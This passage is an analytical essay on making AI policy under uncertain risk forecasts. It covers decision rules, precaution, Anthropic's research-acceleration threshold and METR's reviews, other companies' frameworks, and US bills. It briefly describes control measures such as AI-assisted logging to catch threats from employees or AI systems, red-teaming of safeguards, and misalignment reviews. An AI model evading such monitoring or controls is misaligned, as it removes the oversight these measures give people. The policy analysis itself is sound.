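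Most of the disputed estimates aren't tiny. A few percent is far above the chance that an average house burns down in a given year, and people insure against that. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is close to the mortality rate of Covid-19. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of people would justify drastic measures, but they object that nobody can support the 1%, since there are no similar past cases to base it on, and that writing it as a number gives a guess false precision.

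However, a decision may only require knowing whether the risk is above or below a threshold, and sometimes every serious estimate is on the same side.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that even the direction of a policy's effect is uncertain. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help governments contain a superintelligence. But it could also reduce the number of outsiders able to do safety research, and if many products depend on the same model, attackers can use one flaw against all of them. Suppose an official thinks such a limit has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by two percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by two. The expected reduction is only 0.4 points, and a better estimate of P(doom) wouldn't show whether the policy helps.

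### An invented example

Suppose a government can carry on as before, prepare for dangerous AI, or halt AI development. The losses in this table are invented and in arbitrary units. The last two columns are explained below.

| Policy | Cost if AI is benign | Cost if AI is dangerous | Largest regret | Largest regret if halting costs 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Prepare | 2 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
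| Halt | 20 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are 100*p* for carrying on, 2 + 58*p* for preparing and 20 + 10*p* for halting. Carrying on has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below about 5%, preparing has the lowest from there up to 37.5%, and halting has the lowest above that. Two advisers who estimate *p* at 6% and 35% should therefore both recommend preparing, and they don't need to settle their disagreement about *p* first.

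Under deep uncertainty, people can't agree on any probability. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes two rules that don't need one. The max-min rule picks the policy with the best worst case. Here that is halting, whose worst cost is 30, compared with 60 and 100 for the other policies. The review describes this rule as often too conservative. For example, the rule would still pick halting if a halt cost 59 whether AI was dangerous or benign, while preparing cost 2 in one case and 60 in the other.

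The other rule is to choose the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss under the best policy for the same situation. If AI turns out to be dangerous, carrying on leads to a loss of 100 and halting to a loss of 30, so carrying on has a regret of 70. If AI is benign, halting leads to a loss of 20 and carrying on to none, so halting has a regret of 20. Halting has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the choice under this rule.

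But suppose that the loss from halting is 20 higher in both cases, so 40 if AI is benign and 50 if it is dangerous. The rule then picks preparing. An increase of just over 5 would be enough to change the answer. Leaving out probabilities doesn't end the dispute, because people now have to agree on the losses from a halt instead. Those losses include medicines that nobody would invent and the effects of whatever a rival country does in the meantime, and there is no good record of similar halts to estimate them from.

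Another defect of minimising regret is that adding an option can change the choice even when the rule doesn't choose the new option. Suppose the halt is still the more expensive one, and a permanent worldwide ban is added that costs 60 if AI is benign and 10 if it is dangerous. The maximum regret is then 50 for preparing now, 40 for halting and 60 for the ban, so the rule switches from preparing to halting. Minimising expected cost doesn't have this problem.

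Combining averaging with minimising the largest regret seems better than using either method alone. The climate study *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertainty within each of 100 models, but minimises the largest regret across the models because it has no good way to estimate how likely each one is to be right. The same approach could be applied to the median estimates of the sceptics and the concerned forecasters, 0.1% and 25%, in place of the models. The expected costs of carrying on, preparing and halting are 0.1, 2.1 and 20 under the sceptics' estimate, and 25, 16.5 and 22.5 under the concerned group's.

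If the government prepares, the sceptics think it has wasted about 2 and the concerned group thinks it has done the right thing. If it carries on, the concerned group thinks it has lost 8.5, and if it halts, the sceptics think it has lost 20. Preparing has by far the smallest maximum regret, and assuming a greater loss from a halt doesn't change that. This result assumes that preparation takes few resources and is fairly effective, which the two groups might also dispute.

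### Testing policies against many futures

Robust decision making, a method associated with the think tank RAND, starts from a proposed policy instead of a forecast. Analysts test the policy under many combinations of assumptions, look for the ones under which it does badly, and then either improve the policy or watch for signs that those assumptions are coming true.

An analyst might doubt the invented example's assumption that preparing would reduce the cost of dangerous AI from 100 to 60. If it reduced the cost only to 90, preparing would have the lowest expected cost only for probabilities between 17% and 23%. If it reduced the cost to 40, that range would be 3% to 64%. Finding out whether the preparations work could therefore be more useful than improving the estimate of *p*.

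RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting gives similar advice without the calculations. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to plan for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could do the same for AGI arriving within a few years. The best scenarios to plan for are plausible, would have serious consequences, and have received little preparation so far. Choosing them still requires rough judgements of probability, both to decide which are plausible and to rank them when a ministry can plan for only three. But for that purpose it hardly matters whether a scenario has a 10% or a 20% chance.

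Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts to be conditional on policy, with one estimate of the risk if a government adopts a measure and another if it doesn't. The difference between them is the reduction in risk to use in an expected-value calculation. Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips became a target that the industry planned around, and a confident forecast of early AGI could similarly attract money and talent that make AGI arrive sooner.

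Some policies are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems, and setting up forums for international coordination. Others make sense only on certain timelines. Strict safety rules for the next few years assume that AGI may come soon, while waiting to see how employment changes assumes that there will be time to react. Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each kind of policy to different evidence:

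| Kind of policy | Evidence to act on | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | AI demonstrates a dangerous ability | It can do harm before anyone sells it |
| Research, training and infrastructure | None needed, since support should be continuous | Stopping and restarting is expensive |
| Help for displaced workers | Changes in jobs, wages and productivity | These can be measured as they happen |

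Programmes for displaced workers take years to set up, so they have to be started before anyone needs them. Even then, retraining might not be enough if AI suddenly automated a large share of office work.

Sarma and colleagues recommend reassessing plans when concrete triggers are met, such as AI completing multi-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. AI companies' safety policies already contain their own triggers. But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little, partly because people disagreed about what each result meant.

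That history could equally support committing in advance. If nobody has promised to act at a threshold, people can easily decide after AI crosses it that the threshold wasn't important. A reasonable compromise is to make the review automatic, with a deadline and a named person who has to explain any decision to do nothing. The trigger also has to be something the government can observe, and measuring how much of AI research is automated would require inside access like METR's at Anthropic.

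### The case for precaution

The best argument for acting before the evidence is conclusive is that people can't recover from human extinction or learn from it, as they can from most policy mistakes. A government that delays a safe technology can lift the restriction later and get most of the benefits, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous superintelligence. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, argues that the precautionary principle was made precisely for cases of scientific disagreement, and that opponents of regulation wrongly use the disagreement as a reason to ignore the threat.

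In European law, the precautionary principle says that scientific uncertainty alone is not a reason to postpone regulation. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) gives three conditions for applying it: the potential harm is uncertain, it is serious or irreversible, and doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate measures. AI clearly meets the first two. People disagree about the third, and settling it requires some estimate of the risk under each policy, so the principle doesn't replace expected value. It mainly prevents people from assuming that AI is safe because harm hasn't been proven.

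*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives a more precise version of the argument. In its model, people learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Waiting delays the benefits, but development is risky because they can't undo it. Holding back now lets them stop later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. The paper recommends a speed limit that adapts as people learn.

The paper also argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught researchers a lot. The lack of harm is weaker evidence than it looks, since a gamble with a 5% chance of disaster turns out fine 95% of the time. The argument about learning is stronger, because a pause in 2023 would have stopped research on systems much weaker than today's, and some of the most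 useful safety research needs the stronger ones.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms of too much caution are easy to miss. Compliance costs favour large companies over start-ups, restrictions can hamper defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument that catastrophe is worse than delay would justify almost any amount of spending on safety. The case for precaution is most convincing for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and a long worldwide halt may be neither.

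### The demand for public justification

Narayanan and Kapoor object to acting on risk estimates for a different reason. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and change, it has to explain the ban to the companies and researchers it harms. A 3% risk estimate from a forecaster with a good record is a weak explanation, particularly when another good forecaster estimates 0.1%.

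*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that a government measure needs stronger justification if it restricts an activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. It also gives examples of governments going too far. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making on the internet. The federal government also restricted the export of encryption software, which later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

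Their alternative is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They recommend measures such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents, checking orders for synthetic DNA, and helping hospitals and power grids find their own security flaws. Most of these would be useful even if AI proved harmless, since people could also make a bioweapon or attack a hospital without it. They estimate that restrictions on advanced AI delay its spread by a few months at most, so society needs better defences with or without them. Another paper from RAND suggests that resilience could be a competitive advantage, because countries that adopt AI later but manage its risks better might overtake those that had it first.

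Narayanan and Kapoor are right that democratic governments need reasons their citizens can examine, and many of their proposals deserve support from people on both sides. But their test, that a policy should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible, is too strict. Fire insurance fails it, because people whose houses were never going to burn lose money on insurance. In the invented example, preparing brings a loss of 2 if AI is benign, so it also fails unless it has other benefits worth at least 2. A reader of their 2024 essay proposed the missing half of the test, that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high.

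The principle about freedom also applies to AI companies. Someone who thinks a company's next system has a 10% chance of killing her can reasonably reject being exposed to that risk, and a government that allows the system also takes a side in the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state needs a better reason to forbid something than to allow it. That presumption is fair for most new products, but it weakens as the possible harm to others grows.

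Their view has also shifted somewhat. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. They still want resilience to become central, and call it the most neglected defence.

### Acting on best estimates

People who favor acting on their best estimates can argue that neither a strict precautionary rule nor a requirement that policies be acceptable even at zero risk makes enough use of evidence. The precautionary rule treats a 0.01% risk much like a 30% one, and a policy that must be acceptable at zero risk can't become stronger as the risk rises. Expected-value estimates change with new evidence, and governments already use them for road safety and pollution.

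Acting on a best estimate of the risk doesn't always mean being cautious. Jones showed in earlier work that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI would also greatly reduce deaths from other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people who already exist are counted.

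Whether delaying superintelligence is worthwhile depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, as a much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of humanity. If a superintelligence that went well would have saved nearly all of them, then in each year of delay about 0.75% of the people now alive die who could have been saved, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks another year of safety research would reduce the risk from 20% to 15% should therefore want the delay, while someone who also puts the risk at 20% but thinks the research would reduce it only to 19.9% shouldn't.

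The calculation leaves out people who haven't been born yet. Anyone who gives them substantial weight would accept a long delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Bostrom doesn't endorse the restriction to existing people as his overall view, and in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he describes it as one element that might belong in a more complicated ethical position. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström still objects strongly to the conclusion. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

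Decisions based on best estimates can be very sensitive to a guessed number. Jones's result fell from 15.8% of GDP to zero with a tenfold change in one input, and expert estimates of the risk differ by more than that. A government that uses this method should at least publish the range of inputs for which its decision would stay the same.

### How short timelines shrink the option of waiting

If a government expects better evidence soon, it may do best to wait for it. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, explains that a company should generally demand more than a small expected profit before making an investment it can't reverse, because it may learn by waiting that the investment would be a mistake. The company can also run an inexpensive pilot to learn more before making the big decision.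 Safety research and testing have a similar role in AI policy.

The paper also cites a warning that a delay is an option in this sense only if there is a real chance to act later and a limit to what can go wrong in the meantime. A company that puts off buying software meets both conditions, but a government waiting for evidence on whether superintelligence is dangerous might meet neither if superintelligence is developed first.

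The invented costs can show how much timing matters. Suppose AI has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and a two-year research project will establish for certain whether it is. The government prepares while it waits, at a cost of 2, and halts development if AI is found to be dangerous, at a further cost of 30. If the result comes in time, the expected cost is 2 + 0.5 × 30 = 17. If superintelligence arrives first, the government can rely only on its preparations, and the expected cost is 31. Halting immediately has an expected cost of 25. The table assumes that if superintelligence hasn't arrived yet, its chance of arriving in the next month is always the same.

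| Median time to superintelligence | Chance that it arrives before the result | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 13% | 18.8 |
| 5 years | 24% | 20.4 |
| 2 years | 50% | 24.0 |
| 18 months | 60% | 25.4 |
| 1 year | 75% | 27.5 |

Waiting is better than halting when the median is two years or more and worse when it is 18 months or less, even though the danger and the quality of the evidence stay the same. Faster research can make up for a shorter timeline. If the project took one year instead of two, the expected cost of waiting with an 18-month median would fall to 22.2, making waiting the better choice again.

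Extra time also only helps if researchers can use it to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe in any month below a ceiling and to delay no AI milestone by more than twelve months, so that a rival can't take the lead. Most of the model's numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed and takes 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to TED-AI.

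In this scenario, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research. Its danger would have to be halved 5.8 times, which would take about 17 months if the company put all its computing power into safety. The company has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12, so it can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. If the full-speed period were six months instead of 18, and nothing else changed, the company would have at most 18 months, and the minimum would rise to about 96%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

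Gan's main proposal is for the company to work only on safety at first and then follow its original development plan. In the model, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can do the same AI research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for this plan to keep both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and all of it in the first two. An 8% chance of losing control of AI is still very high, and the plan works only if safety methods developed for weaker systems also work on stronger ones.

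MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that we can't always leave the hardest decisions to future AI systems that are better at making them, as some people hope to do. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years, governments will face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. Some of these will come up before AI is good enough to help. For instance, a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, so governments need rules about who controls the most capable systems before those systems exist.

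## Forecasts in company policies and laws

Anyone who writes rules for AI systems that don't exist yet has to specify when the rules will apply. Regulators of older industries often use a risk threshold, a maximum probability of a stated harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year. Aircraft designers have to show that any failure that would bring down an airliner is expected to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they commit to act. One example is being able to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.

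Companies prefer capability thresholds because they can test what a model does, while nobody can test the probability that it will cause a catastrophe. AI also has no equivalent of the decades of failure records that engineers have. But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company is accepting. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and then base its decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose the acceptable level of risk.

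Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic, and that about 20 groups a year try to cause one (both numbers are invented). AI may then raise each group's chance of success by at most one in 20,000. Experts would estimate which test score corresponds to that much help, and the company would use that score as its limit. If there are really 200 such groups, the limit allows ten times the intended risk, but critics can see the estimate of 20 and dispute it. A company that picks its limit without these steps makes the same guesses but does not disclose them.

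### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it observes or expects "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The baseline is the faster of the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

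Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. The threshold is therefore a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. The factor of 1.97 that METR calculated from one indicator in Anthropic's August risk report corresponds to a gain of about 76-fold (9^1.97). The range in METR's later assessment, from 1.3 to 3, corresponds to gains of 17-fold to 729-fold. Because this range is so wide, it matters very little whether the best estimate is just above or just below 2.

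Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version excludes cases in which AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or slowing. For example, if computing power stopped growing while AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain would still be ninefold, so Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as met. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which may not happen if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution. That's a fair reason, but it means a company could hand most of its research over to AI without crossing this part of the threshold.

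According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report was less definite than Anthropic's public statement that the factor was still below 2. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. METR considered an early crossing plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models hadn't crossed the threshold.

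By the autumn, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of one paragraph in its prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its general pace and what it expected of future models, not on what it had seen current models do.

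Cotra, who works at METR, had reached the same conclusion four days earlier by comparing METR's assessment with the two conditions in Anthropic's policy. Her reading is reasonable, but METR's central estimate was almost exactly at the threshold, and its estimate from all developers' models was well below it. Anthropic's determination doesn't fully confirm her view, because she relied on progress METR had measured, while Anthropic relied partly on progress it expects.

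Counting expected progress makes sense because benchmark scores reflect research that a company did months earlier, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But it leaves outsiders with little to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

### What the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious research on security. It also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It plans systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and wants its own testers to become better at getting around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to try. It has to describe its progress in its risk reports, which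 it publishes every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry at this threshold are much more demanding. Under them, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither well-funded attackers nor insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

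The main effect of Anthropic's policy change in February is that it no longer has to pause if the required safeguards aren't ready. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The 2025 version already included a threshold for dramatic acceleration, with its own required safeguards. If those rules had still applied in November, Anthropic would have had to have the safeguards ready or pause. The new rules instead require it to carry out its plans and explain itself publicly.

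Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model that crosses the threshold, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic would delay until it can do the same. Neither situation is likely while several companies have models of similar strength and outsiders know little about their safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it.

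The new policy requires more disclosure than the old one. For instance, if Anthropic concluded that the risk from the whole industry was high but went ahead because its own systems added little to it, it would have to publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. If this argument played a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, would both have to approve.

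The policy is less clear about outside review, which it requires when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold. On 9 November, the day before announcing that the threshold was met, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, though it was uncertain about this. Anthropic could therefore claim that the rule doesn't apply yet because no current model has crossed the threshold. But its plan for this threshold promises outside review without that condition, so avoiding review this way would look bad.

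The July version of Anthropic's policy was still in force according to the company's policy page, updated on 2 December. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

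### Who has to forecast

Anthropic's rivals have thresholds for the same danger, but don't have to predict when they will reach them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" level for AI that improves itself. A model reaches this level if it outperforms human research scientists, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it could prepare safeguards in time, but the 2025 version doesn't require it to predict a date.

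The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes somewhat closer to relying on a forecast. Its tests have an alert level below each threshold, meant to warn the company if a model might cross the threshold before the next round of testing. To choose the alert level, the company has to guess how much progress the next few months will bring, but it doesn't have to predict a date. Google reports that its Gemini 4 Argon model has not reached the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that Google will report a crossing by the end of 2027. That figure depends on how willing Google is to report a crossing as well as on how good its models become.

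Companies that sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) have to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers. Signing is a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. For each major kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, a company has to define tiers based mainly on what its models can do, including at least one tier that it hasn't reached. It then has to estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with others. The company has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

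The code is less strict about probabilities. A company must estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, but it can do so in words, for example by calling a risk "moderate". Two companies can therefore use the same word for risks that differ a hundredfold. Allowing estimates in words fits Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's view that risk estimates aren't yet reliable enough to base decisions on directly.

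Companies must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Outsiders may therefore never learn how accurate the predicted dates were. Publishing each estimate a year or two later would create a track record without revealing much about a company's current plans.

### Bills in the US Congress

GovAI calls company frameworks a foundation for the AI Act and for state laws in California and New York. As of early December 2026, the United States had no comparable federal law, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, and all three would leave stricter state laws in place.

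Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release relies on tests of a finished model, so it doesn't need a forecast. But a company can use a model for its own research long before releasing it, and the danger of runaway self-improvement would begin during that period. A limit on the speed of progress could cover it, but officials would face the same measurement problem as Anthropic and METR, and companies would likely contest every result. Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January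 2027, they would start in July 2028, by which time the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher to exist.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can change when AGI arrives by attracting investment. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody expects it to, and every ten percentage points in the consensus forecast attract enough investment to add four points to that chance. If forecasters publish 30%, the real chance becomes 42%. The only accurate forecast is 50%, since 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50, and it would be accurate partly because investors believed it.

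Warnings can have the opposite effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if the government does nothing and 4% if it acts, and that it acts only when the published risk is at least 10%. If forecasters publish 20%, the government acts and the risk is 4%. If they publish 4%, it does nothing and the risk is 20%. Any single number they publish will therefore be wrong. Forecasters can solve this by publishing the risk both with and without government action, which is also more useful to the government.

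Anthropic similarly gave up its pause commitment because of a forecast about its rivals. It explains that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Giving up the commitment gives rivals more reason to expect that Anthropic won't stop either. If every company reasons this way, each will be right that the others will keep going, even if each would have stopped had the rest done so.

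Forecasts can also prompt calls to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, arguing that AI was increasingly building its successors. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted his appeal with METR's finding two months later. The appeal is compatible with the finding if he wants all companies to slow down together, but Anthropic had evidently not slowed down by then.

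Government restrictions on AI make forecasts harder to score. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments restrict AI and no such system appears by then, supporters can say that the forecast's condition wasn't met, while critics can say that the restrictions were too weak to matter. Forecasters could reduce such disputes by stating beforehand what would count as a slowdown, such as a year in which the largest training run grows by less than 50%. Even then, only the estimate for the policies governments adopt can be tested.

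### Interests and hidden evidence

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how fast AI is progressing. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, self-improving AI is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. A company with that plan benefits when investors believe self-improvement is close, and any company can be sued for hiding a known risk from investors. But a company whose AI is above a safety threshold faces extra duties and more attention from regulators. Anthropic's financial interests therefore don't show whether its forecasts are too early or too late.

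Anthropic's best-known forecast, that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, looked too early to some outsiders. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction but would have preferred a more precise one, with intermediate predictions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is more careful, saying that AI capable of designing its own successor isn't inevitable but could arrive before most institutions are ready.

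Independent forecasters have interests too. Someone famous for predicting AGI soon, or for dismissing it, loses standing if proved wrong, and an organisation that sells forecasts gains from seeming precise. These pressures are probably weaker than a company's, and outsiders can more easily check forecasts that come with a public model.

Outside evaluators depend on companies for access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it worked unpaid and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. It also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any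 part. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions.

METR has criticised Anthropic under such terms. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR found that the evidence didn't adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR accepted the report's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have rejected it on Anthropic's evidence alone.

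Anthropic's rules for future reviewers address some of these problems. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't have family or romantic ties to its staff. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company redacted its report. The rules also exclude teams whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. This dependence is harder to judge than a financial interest, because an evaluator that takes no money from AI companies can still lose much of its influence if they stop giving it access.

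None of this gives the public the evidence itself. Anthropic redacted METR's acceleration assessment because the details could help its rivals. That concern is real, but it applies most strongly to the most important evidence. The redacted material included forecasts of how future models will perform, and Anthropic partly based its November decision on the same kind of evidence.

Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts that it required some redactions. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material. Lawmakers could then examine the forecasts without revealing them to competitors, though they would need technical staff to judge them.
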